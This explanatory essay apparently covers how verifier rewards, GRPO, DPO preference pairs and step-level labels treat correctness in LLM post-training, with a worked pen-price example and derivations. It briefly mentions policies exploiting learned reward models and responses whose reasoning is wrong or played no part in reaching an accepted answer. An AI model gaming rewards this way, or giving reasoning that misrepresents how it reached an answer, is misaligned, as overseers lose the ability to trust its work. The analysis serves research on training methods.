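# What is lost when ground-truth correctness is recast as pairwise preference

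## Three training signals for a task with a checkable answer

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Then, in post-training, developers sample responses from the model, attach feedback to them, and adjust the model to make better responses more probable. Much of that feedback comes from people, or from other models standing in for people, because most requests have no answer that a machine could check. Some requests do, such as a school mathematics problem with a known result or a programming exercise with tests that the code either passes or fails.

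When a task has a checkable answer, developers can train on the result of the check, on comparisons built from those results in which a right response beats a wrong one, or on labels for the individual steps of the written reasoning. These three signals carry different information about the same response, so one can reward a response that another penalises.

### The verifier's reward

Post-training takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *policy*, acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training changes $\theta$, which moves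 probability from some responses to others.

A *verifier* is a program that checks a response against ground truth, such as a reference answer or a test suite, and returns a number, the *verifier reward*. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), in which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. Their verifier returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Others had trained models on the correctness of their final answers in mathematics before the name was introduced.

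The check covers little of the response. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the *Tulu 3* verifier extracts the final number in the response and compares it with the stored answer, so nothing written before that number affects the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek treated this narrowness as an advantage. It trained a model called R1-Zero on final-answer correctness, plus an equally weighted reward for following the required format, and deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also declined to use a learned model to supply the reward on these tasks, because it had found that policies learn to exploit such models' errors when training runs long enough.

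Verifiers make errors too. The *Tulu 3* team found that extracting the answer in three ways instead of one could raise reported scores on a set of competition problems by up to 10 points, which means that the simpler program had been marking many correct responses wrong because of their formatting. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied harder cases, such as answers that are matrices or piecewise functions. They collected 168 responses on which a popular rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. Because the sample includes only disagreements, that figure doesn't estimate how often the checker fails overall. These errors are mostly absent when the answer is a whole number, and one can then treat the verifier as exact.

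A reward has no effect until some rule turns it into a change in $\theta$. The rule that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper variant of an established algorithm called PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each response against the prediction. GRPO does without the second network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses from the policy, obtains their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives response $i$ the *advantage*

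$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the response up and a negative one pushes it down, in proportion to its size, within limits on how far a single update may move the policy and with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question; DeepSeek used 16 for R1-Zero.

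With rewards of 1 and 0, the group mean is the share of the group that the verifier accepted, which estimates the policy's *pass rate* on that prompt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes the same objective with rewards of +1 and −1, and *Tulu 3* uses 10 and 0. The choice hardly matters in GRPO, which would produce identical advantages from all three, because subtracting the mean cancels any shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a sound opening step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the error that made the answer wrong.

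### Preference pairs

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks which is better, but not by how much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought such pairs into modern reinforcement learning, though not for text. People watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the one they preferred. The researchers asked for comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. People could also mark two clips as equally good, which the researchers recorded as an even split, or as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

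To get from comparisons to scores they used a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952, and which also underlies the rating of chess players. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the scores of two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that $y_1$ wins against $y_2$ at

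$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

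Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted choice. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of −5 and −6, so no number of comparisons can show which pair describes the responses. The level of the rewards that Christiano and colleagues learned was therefore arbitrary, and they had to normalise it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), compares fitting scores to pairs with another way of training a reward model, a network that scores responses. In the other method, the network learns from single responses labelled right or wrong and predicts the label. Its output estimates the probability that a response is correct, which has a fixed meaning from one problem to the next, unlike a score fitted to pairs.

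Developers used to work in two stages, fitting a reward model to the pairs and then running reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the pairs directly. Their derivation starts from the usual aim of that second stage, which is to earn a high average score without moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this training. The policy that does this best has a known form:

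$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how heavily departures from the reference count, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can afford to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains involves nothing but the policy and the reference. Write $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a response has become since training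 began. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\, h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) \,] \big) \Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning response in a pair, $y_l$ is the losing one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The loss falls as the winner's $h_\theta$ rises relative to the loser's, even when both responses lose probability, as long as the loser loses more. This causes problems in training. This loss, called DPO, is the standard example of a *pairwise preference loss*, a training objective that depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses.

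The property that lets DPO use little compute also discards the level of the score. This seems to matter little for human preferences, because the level was never observed, but a verifier measures it.

A developer can still use a verifier's results to train a model with DPO. Christiano and colleagues had already done the equivalent as a control in their robot and game experiments. They replaced the human judge with a program that looked up the true reward of both clips and preferred the higher, or returned a tie when the two were equal. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) uses questions with known correct answers. The model writes several responses to each question, and these are sorted into pairs with a correct response as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. The model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss plus a term that directly raises the probability of the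 winner. The new model then writes the responses for the next round.

One reason to recast correctness as preference is that DPO takes less compute than PPO. When the *Tulu 3* team compared the two on human-style preferences, a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one. The team used the same PPO machinery for its verifier rewards, so the gap should carry over to them at least roughly.

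DPO and GRPO also tend to differ in where their responses come from. DPO in its original form is *offline*, meaning it trains on responses collected beforehand. GRPO is *online*, meaning it samples new responses from the current policy during training. Shao and colleagues isolated this factor by comparing offline and online versions of training on correct responses only, with the same rule for judging correctness. The two performed similarly early on, but the online version later did clearly better. If GRPO beats DPO on a benchmark, part of the margin may therefore come from online sampling rather than from the absence of pairs.

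### Step labels

*Process supervision* means training on labels for individual reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) began the systematic comparison of these labels with outcome labels for language models. The DeepMind team gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that one would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and everything after it as incorrect.

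OpenAI applied the approach at a larger scale the following year. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, with a third option, neutral, for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They trained on labels only up to the first wrong step and left the rest of the solution unjudged. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead labels a step by whether it is valid given the steps before it, so a step after a mistake can still count as valid. Liu and colleagues distinguish all such labels of correctness from labels of *value*, which estimate how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from a given step onwards. The two can differ because a valid step may not bring the solution any closer to the answer.

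Step labels cost far more than a verifier's reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) cites the 800,000 human labels needed for only 12,000 problems, and adds that automatic substitutes for human annotators have themselves mostly relied on ground-truth answers. In practice, a developer trains a *process reward model* on the available labels and uses it to score new steps. Shao and colleagues use those scores in GRPO by normalising them across all the steps in the group, then giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one.

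### Five answers to one problem

A small problem can show how the signals differ. If three pens cost £2, what do 12 pens cost with 25% off? Twelve pens cost 4 × £2 = £8 at full price, so they cost £6 with the discount. The comparison uses five responses to this problem.

S1 computes 12/3 = 4, then 4 × 2 = 8, then 8 × 0.75 = 6. S2 reaches 8 the same way and correctly works out a discount of 2, but then writes 8 − 2 = 5. S3 computes 12 × 2 = 24, as though each pen cost £2, and then 24 × 0.25 = 6, as though the customer paid the discount instead of the remainder. The first error triples the price and the second divides it by three, so they cancel. S4 just adds numbers from the problem, 12 + 3 + 2 = 17.

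S5 has the same text as S1, word for word, but the model that produced it had settled on 6 before writing the first step, and the steps played no part in reaching the answer. (A model with fixed parameters repeats the same internal computation whenever it produces the same text from the same prompt. S1 and S5 must therefore come from two different models, or from one model at two points in its training, with the responses pooled afterwards.)

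| Response | Final answer | Verifier reward | GRPO advantage | Pairs won / lost / tied | Valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: sound solution | 6 | 1 | +0.82 | 2 / 0 / 2 | 3 of 3 |
| S2: slip in the last line | 5 | 0 | −1.22 | 0 / 3 / 1 | 3 of 4 |
| S3: two errors that cancel | 6 | 1 | +0.82 | 2 / 0 / 2 | 0 of 2 |
| S4: adds the numbers | 17 | 0 | −1.22 | 0 / 3 / 1 | 0 of 1 |
| S5: same text as S1, answer fixed beforehand | 6 | 1 | +0.82 | 2 / 0 / 2 | 3 of 3 |

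The verifier accepts three of the five responses. If the five form one GRPO group, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, which gives the two advantages in the table. Of the ten possible pairs, six pair a right answer with a wrong one. The other four are ties, three between right answers and one between the wrong answers, S2 and S4. DPO needs a winner and a loser in every pair, so a data set built from the verifier's results would include the six and drop the four ties.

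The verifier gives S3 full reward and S2 none, and in the pairs, S3 and S1 both beat S2. The step labels reverse the order of S2 and S3, because three of S2's four steps are correct and neither of S3's two steps is. Lightman and colleagues use the term "false positive" for a response like S3, which reaches a correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and they note that automatic grading misgrades it.

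How far the step labels favour S2 depends on how a developer uses them. One option is to use the 1s and 0s directly in the step-based GRPO of Shao and colleagues, in place of a reward model's scores. The group has 13 steps, 9 of them valid, so a valid step normalises to +0.67 and an invalid one to −1.5. The opening step of S2 then receives an advantage of +0.5, its faulty last line −1.5, and the opening step of S3 −3. Scoring each whole solution with a single number gives a less precise result. Lightman and colleagues multiply together the probabilities that each step is correct, and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* takes the lowest step score. With perfect labels, both methods give S2 and S3 a score of zero because each contains at least one bad step, but neither method ever puts S3 ahead.

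S1 and S5 match in every column, and they would match in any added column that came from reading the text. The verifier compares the same final number, an annotator checks the same three steps, and in the DPO loss both responses are the same $y$ with the same probability. A more careful judge would not help, because the two differ in whether the written steps produced the answer. Evidence about that has to come from outside the finished text, for instance from changing a step and checking whether the answer changes too.

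A complaint that preference training "loses" correctness can refer to information that the conversion to pairs removes or to information that the verifier never recorded. We can identify the first kind by building the six pairs from the verifier's results for the five responses (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and checking what in that list can no longer be worked out from the pairs. The second kind includes the three good steps in S2, the two bad steps in S3 and the history of S5. These were missing from the list before anyone formed a pair, so going back from DPO to direct training on the verifier's reward would not recover them. An experiment in which a DPO-trained model writes unsound solutions is therefore evidence against the conversion only if a model trained directly on the same verifier's rewards, with responses from the same source, writes sounder ones.

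## Right or wrong: what a set of pairs still says about correctness

The verifier returned 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 for the five responses to the pen problem, which make six pairs. Anyone who has all six pairs and knows they come from a right-or-wrong check can rebuild the list. S1, S3 and S5 won, so they are right, and S2 and S4 lost, so they are wrong. A complete set of pairs therefore keeps every label when the group contains at least one right and one wrong response.

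When all the responses in a group get the same label, they form no pairs, so information is lost. Information is also lost when a developer keeps only some of the pairs. The training loss does not use all the information in the pairs either.

### When neither response is right

Suppose the model solves the pen problem in all five attempts. No response beats another, so the group adds nothing to the data set. Five failures would add nothing either, so nobody can tell from the data whether the model always succeeded or always failed. Recording the ties wouldn't help. Christiano and colleagues kept ties as even splits, which train a reward model to give both responses the same score. The ten ties among five responses would pull their scores together whether the responses were all right or all wrong, but wouldn't determine what that shared score should be.

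Pairs from mixed groups leave that value open too, since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proves that even adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes no predicted choice. This freedom to shift scores causes the practical difficulty. A reward model might give right responses 4 and wrong ones 1 on one problem, but 0 and −3 on another. It would order every pair correctly, with the same loss as if it had used 4 and 1 on both problems. Yet no single threshold would separate right from wrong, because a wrong response to the first problem outscores a right response to the second. A trained network may happen to use similar score levels on similar problems, but the loss does not require it.

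This does not harm a developer who samples several responses and returns the highest-scoring one, as long as at least one is right. If all of them are wrong, the procedure still returns one. The developer needs a score with a fixed meaning to abstain on such a problem or remove it from a training set.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can suffer without an absolute measure of correctness. Developers without reference answers sometimes reward whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model is consistently wrong, this reward reinforces the mistake, and the responses become more uniform as training goes on. With a small Qwen model, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 95% to about 80%. *CoVerRL* has the same model also judge whether the majority answer is correct, and drops a question when most of those judgements are negative. With this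 method, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%, and first-attempt accuracy averaged 2.7 to 3.8 points higher across three models. The method also trains the model to correct its own errors, so the filter may not explain the whole gain. But comparing responses that share one wrong answer gives no reason to reject them all, so removing those questions required an absolute judgement.

*DPO Unchained* (2025) distinguishes a person who cannot choose between two options from one who rejects both because neither is good enough. Economists' standard way to model such a rejection is to add an "outside option", the choice to take nothing on offer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds a reward model on this idea. Labellers may reject every candidate, and the model scores each response relative to a rejection threshold that it learns for the prompt, so a score of zero means "just acceptable".

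A verifier's labels are enough to add the outside option. One can add an imaginary response with a fixed score of 0 to every group and rank it below every right response and above every wrong one. If a real response has score $s$, the Bradley–Terry loss on its pair with the imaginary one is $-\log \sigma(s)$ when the response is right and $-\log \sigma(-s)$ when it is wrong. This is binary cross-entropy, the loss developers use to train a classifier to label single responses correct or incorrect. The ordinary pairwise model lacks only the classifier's fixed reference point.

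Developers train verifier models in both ways. Unlike the checking program, these models score responses without seeing the reference answer. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) uses the classifier loss on 16 responses to each of about 7,300 competition problems. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) samples 32,000 problems and trains on every pair of a right and a wrong response, with a penalty that keeps the scores close to zero. This level is convenient but isn't tied to correctness. If a batch has only right responses or only wrong ones, it contains no such pairs, so the loss consists only of the penalty, which pulls the scores towards zero in both cases.

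Pairs can be the better training signal if the task is just to pick the best response. *HSRM* (2026) trained one verifier architecture on the same responses with the pairwise loss, the classifier loss, and a loss that fits a complete ranking of the candidates. The pairwise version did best. On GSM8K, it chose a right response from eight candidates for 85.9% of problems. Its AUC within a problem, which is the share of right–wrong pairs it orders correctly with ties counted as half, was 0.718, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The result on a second benchmark was similar. Both measures compare responses only to the same problem, so neither would change if every score on one problem rose by 100. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pairs help a verifier choose among responses, but it doesn't test whether the verifier can tell when to reject them all.

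*OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a larger advantage for comparison, this time with a language model as judge. The test used 500 pairs of programs, each with one that passed a hidden test suite and one that failed. When the judge saw the programs one at a time, it was right about 96.4% of the working programs but only 62.2% of the faulty ones, and it got both members of a pair right 59.2% of the time. When it compared the two, it chose the working program 86.2% of the time. Much of that gap comes from the scoring. If the separate verdicts were simply pass or fail, those figures imply that the judge gave both programs the same verdict in about 40% of pairs, nearly always a pass. Settling these ties by coin toss would raise the one-at-a-time method to about 79%. The comparison also benefited from the guarantee that one program worked, since the judge would have had to choose one even if both were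 faulty.

### How much each problem counts

The verifier's results for a group also include the share of responses that are right. To see what happens to this share, suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group from the current policy are right, and let $\hat p = k/G$ be the group's pass rate. Let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the *score-gradient* of response $i$, the direction to move the parameters to make that response more probable. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $s_i$ over the right responses and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones.

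GRPO moves the parameters along the sum of the $s_i$, each multiplied by its advantage. Leave out the division by the standard deviation for now, as a later variant named Dr. GRPO does. A right response then has an advantage of $1 - \hat p$ and a wrong one $-\hat p$. There are $G\hat p$ right responses and $G(1-\hat p)$ wrong ones, so the sum is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = G\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,\bar s_+ - G(1-\hat p)\,\hat p\,\bar s_- = G\,\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

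The bracket gives the direction of the update, away from the wrong responses and towards the right ones, and the factor in front gives this prompt's weight. Restoring the division by the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ for a list of 1s and 0s, changes only the weight, which becomes $G\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove both results for any group size, up to the constant $G$. The proof covers the first update on freshly sampled responses and leaves out GRPO's limits on policy movement and its penalty for drifting from the reference model.

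For DPO, one step on a single pair moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\,\big(s_w - s_l\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the score-gradients of the winner and the loser. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both values of $h_\theta$ are zero and the weight is $\beta/2$ for every pair. If the developer draws one right and one wrong response per prompt at random, the average step is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. The direction is the same as in GRPO, but the pass rate has dropped out. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts has the same weight as one that it solves in half of them.

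If the developer keeps every pair, the number of pairs from each prompt determines its pass rate, up to a swap of right and wrong. A group with $k$ right responses yields $k(G-k)$ pairs, which equals $G^2\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Summing the steps over all these pairs gives the same weighting as GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. This information is lost if someone equalizes the number of pairs across prompts. For groups of eight, the table gives the weight of a prompt relative to one whose responses split four to four.

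| Right responses out of 8 | GRPO without the division, or DPO on all pairs | GRPO | DPO on one pair per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a group with one right response out of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so GRPO gives the right response an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones −0.38, which sum to zero. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.875 and −0.125, about a third as large. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same calculation for other group sizes and finds that with a single right response among 64 to 128, leaving out this division shrinks the advantages by a factor of up to ten. In the pairwise version, the right response appears as the winner in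 one pair or in seven, depending on how many pairs the developer keeps.

These weights amount to different training goals. Averaged over all responses the policy might produce, the update without the division follows the gradient of the true pass rate $p$. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, show that with the division and a large group, GRPO instead increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. By the same algebra, training on one pair per prompt increases the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising the pass rate on a hard problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another problem's from 50% to 51% without the division, from 50% to 54% in GRPO, and from 50% to 67% with one pair per prompt. Keeping a single pair therefore shifts effort towards problems that the model almost never or almost always solves.

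Such problems are common. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's pass rate on each over 64 attempts. Their large-group formula gives problems with a pass rate below 10% or above 90% a combined 13.9% of the total weight without the division and 24.7% with it. They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts. The hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.88 without the division and 0.99 with it. Each simulated prompt has its own single parameter, so progress on one can't affect another. In a real language model the prompts share all their parameters, and the simulation doesn't show whether the extra weight on extreme problems is worth having there.

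### What GRPO also fails to learn

The last row of the table is zero in every column. When a group's responses are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a hard question on which all eight responses fail, so generating them contributes nothing to the update. The probability of a uniform group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 66% for groups of eight on a problem with a 5% pass rate. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform, and 17% of groups of 64. The Llama model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never, so any group drawn from its recorded responses to those problems is uniform, whatever its size.

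GRPO also fails to use uniform groups, because subtracting the group mean removes the level from its update, just as taking differences removes it from the DPO loss. But a developer who runs GRPO still has the verifier's results, and can drop a problem that the model always solves or sample more responses to one that it never solves. Someone who receives only the pairs sees neither problem. Bay and Yearick mention an existing alternative, which is to score each response against a fixed number instead of the group mean. An all-wrong group would then produce an update, but if the policy has no chance of solving the problem, those updates average out to zero, because there is no right response to move probability towards.

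### Training on two responses at a time

The shared direction has led several researchers to describe GRPO as a form of preference training. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective as a contrast over all right–wrong pairs in the group. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that GRPO and DPO are equivalent "up to positive weighting". The weighting matters because each update sums over many prompts, so changing their weights can change the update's direction. DPO's weights also change during training. The factor $\sigma(-\beta[\dots])$ shrinks as the policy separates a pair, whereas GRPO's weight depends only on the rewards in a new group. The equivalence therefore describes a first step and doesn't predict how the two methods compare after thousands of steps.

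If GRPO works by contrasting right responses with wrong ones, a group of two should be enough. In such a group, the advantages are +1 and −1 when one response is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of 2 with groups of 16 on three models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, training for ten passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Each batch held 512 responses, from 256 prompts for groups of 2 and 32 prompts for groups of 16, and the learning rate was eight times as high for groups of 2. The smaller groups used 12.5% as many responses and 21% as much training time as the groups of 16, and reached 98.1% of their average performance on five benchmarks.

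That percentage includes what the models could do before training. Based on the reported scores, training with groups of two produced about 94% of the improvement in average accuracy that groups of 16 did. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning, the figure is about 85%, which is still high for an eighth of the responses. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a similar trade-off between groups of 4 and 32. Models trained with larger groups learned more from the same number of problems, but the best group size depended on the computing budget, and small groups did better when it was low.

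In Wu and colleagues' own analysis, the pass rate still affects training through how often mixed pairs appear. Two random responses to a problem with pass rate $p$ differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$. Each mixed pair has the same weight, but mixed pairs appear more often on problems of medium difficulty. Averaged over many draws, the advantage is $1-p$ for a right response and $-p$ for a wrong one, which is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. The pass rate would lose this influence if a developer sampled 16 responses to each problem and saved one right–wrong pair from every mixed group, which is a natural way to build a DPO data set. The experiment also didn't test the DPO loss, because both arms used new responses and GRPO's update.

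Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, argue the opposite, that GRPO wastes pairwise information. They point out that a group of $G$ responses contains up to about $G^2/2$ comparisons, which GRPO reduces to $G$ advantages, and they add a DPO-style term over the pairs in each group. Across three models, this made almost no difference on GSM8K, the benchmark they trained on, but raised first-attempt accuracy on AMC23, a set of competition problems, by 1.9 to 5.6 points. With a right-or-wrong reward, the argument about wasted information cannot be correct, because the $G$ labels determine every comparison. Yari and Koto's reward also scored format and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, so one right response could rank above another. Their gains may come from those finer rankings or from the extra term's different weighting of pairs, but they don't show that GRPO had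 discarded anything about correctness.

### What the loser got wrong

Many verifiers check more than one requirement. A program may have to pass several tests, and a mathematics solution may have to give the right number in a prescribed format. If the verifier accepts only responses that meet every requirement, a pair shows that the loser missed at least one requirement, but not which ones.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, give an example on GSM8K. A response succeeded if its answer was correct and in a "box", the notation for marking a final result. Before training, their Qwen2.5 model gave the correct answer in 60% of responses, used the box in 42%, and did both in 30%, so about four in ten failures had the right answer and lacked only the box. If such a response loses to a full success, the pair doesn't show that its answer was correct. Cieślak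 and Łubiński then trained the model with DPO on pairs ranked by two learned scorers, one for format and one for correctness. The success rate rose from 30% to 65%, mostly because the model now used the box 98% of the time. The rate of correct answers rose only from 60% to 65%.

Training directly on a single pass-or-fail reward would have hidden the same thing. The reason for the failure is lost when the verifier combines its checks into one number, before anyone forms a pair. A developer who wants to keep the reason has to store a label for each requirement. Human preference labels have this weakness to a greater degree, because nobody writes down the requirements. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with two outputs, one for preference pairs and one for separate ratings of attributes such as correctness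 and verbosity. Policies trained against it on unfamiliar kinds of prompt improved more than those trained against a reward model based only on the pairs. Another preference-trained model judged the improvement, so the comparison is less firm than a check against known answers.

Missing reasons also distort the evaluation of verifiers, which was Cieślak and Łubiński's main subject. Suppose that a developer wants to know whether the format scorer still works, and measures its AUC on the policy's latest responses. Each pair for this test sets a full success against a failure. Let $q$ be the share of failures that already have the right format, so that their answers must be wrong. Then

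$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\mathrm{own}} + q\,A_{\mathrm{cross}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{own}}$ is the format scorer's accuracy on pairs whose losing response has the wrong format, the error it is meant to detect. $A_{\mathrm{cross}}$ is its accuracy on pairs in which both responses have the right format. The scorer has no basis for choosing between two such responses, so it should get about half of these pairs right.

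| GSM8K format scorer | $q$ | AUC | $A_{\mathrm{own}}$ | $A_{\mathrm{cross}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.16 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.96 | 0.506 | 0.995 | 0.489 |

The AUC fell almost to the level of guessing only because the mix of failures changed; the scorer stayed nearly perfect at its own task. Even a flawless format checker's AUC would have fallen, from 0.922 to 0.519. Before training, an AUC of 0.919 with $q = 0.16$ implies that $A_{\mathrm{own}}$ lies between 0.90 and 1. After training, an AUC of 0.506 with $q = 0.96$ is compatible with any value from 0 to 1, so it contains no information about the ability the developer wanted to measure.

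A developer who chooses a scorer by the total can end up with a worse one, because picking up signs of the other requirement raises a scorer's total even if it is worse at its own. Cieślak and Łubiński constructed such a case from a set of comments labelled by emotion. A scorer that looked only for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 on annoyance and 0.442 on the combined target. One that mixed in signs of gratitude had an AUC of 0.570 on annoyance but 0.681 on the combined target. They chose this example after seeing the data, and no such reversal occurred on GSM8K.

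They also tested the effect of retraining the scorer in response to a low total. The task was to propose heart-signal processing pipelines that fit within limits on memory and running time, and the scorers began with a perfect AUC on the limits. Retraining them on the latest responses with combined pass-or-fail labels lowered that AUC by 0.09 to 0.12 for small neural networks and by 0.43 to 0.48 for decision-tree models. Separate, correct labels for the limits did not always prevent the drop, because the improved policy produced too few violations to learn from, and in one setting the AUC still fell by 0.235. It stayed at 1.000 when the researchers kept the separate labels and added an equal number of responses the policy gave before training, when it still often broke the limits. The scorers were small and the limits were exact, so the drop may differ for a large verifier that checks something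 vaguer.

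## Why a preference loss can make the right answer less likely

A developer who turns a verifier's results into pairs usually also replaces GRPO's update with the DPO loss, and often replaces fresh samples from the policy with a fixed collection of responses. Either change can affect the model even when the pairs preserve every label. For example, DPO can lower the probability of responses that the verifier marked as right.

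### A loss that depends only on the gap

For one pair, let $m = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$ be the *margin*, which measures how much more the winner has gained than the loser, on a logarithmic scale, since training began. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. Differentiating it with respect to the two log-probabilities gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

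Training moves against these derivatives, so it pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal force. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss into a part that raises the winner and a part that lowers the loser, with the same weight on both. This weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, regardless of which response moved.

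Suppose the log-probability of the right response falls by 1 and that of the wrong one by 4. The margin is now 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.554. Yet the right response has become 63% less likely. The loss would be the same if the right response had become about twenty times as likely and the wrong one had not changed.

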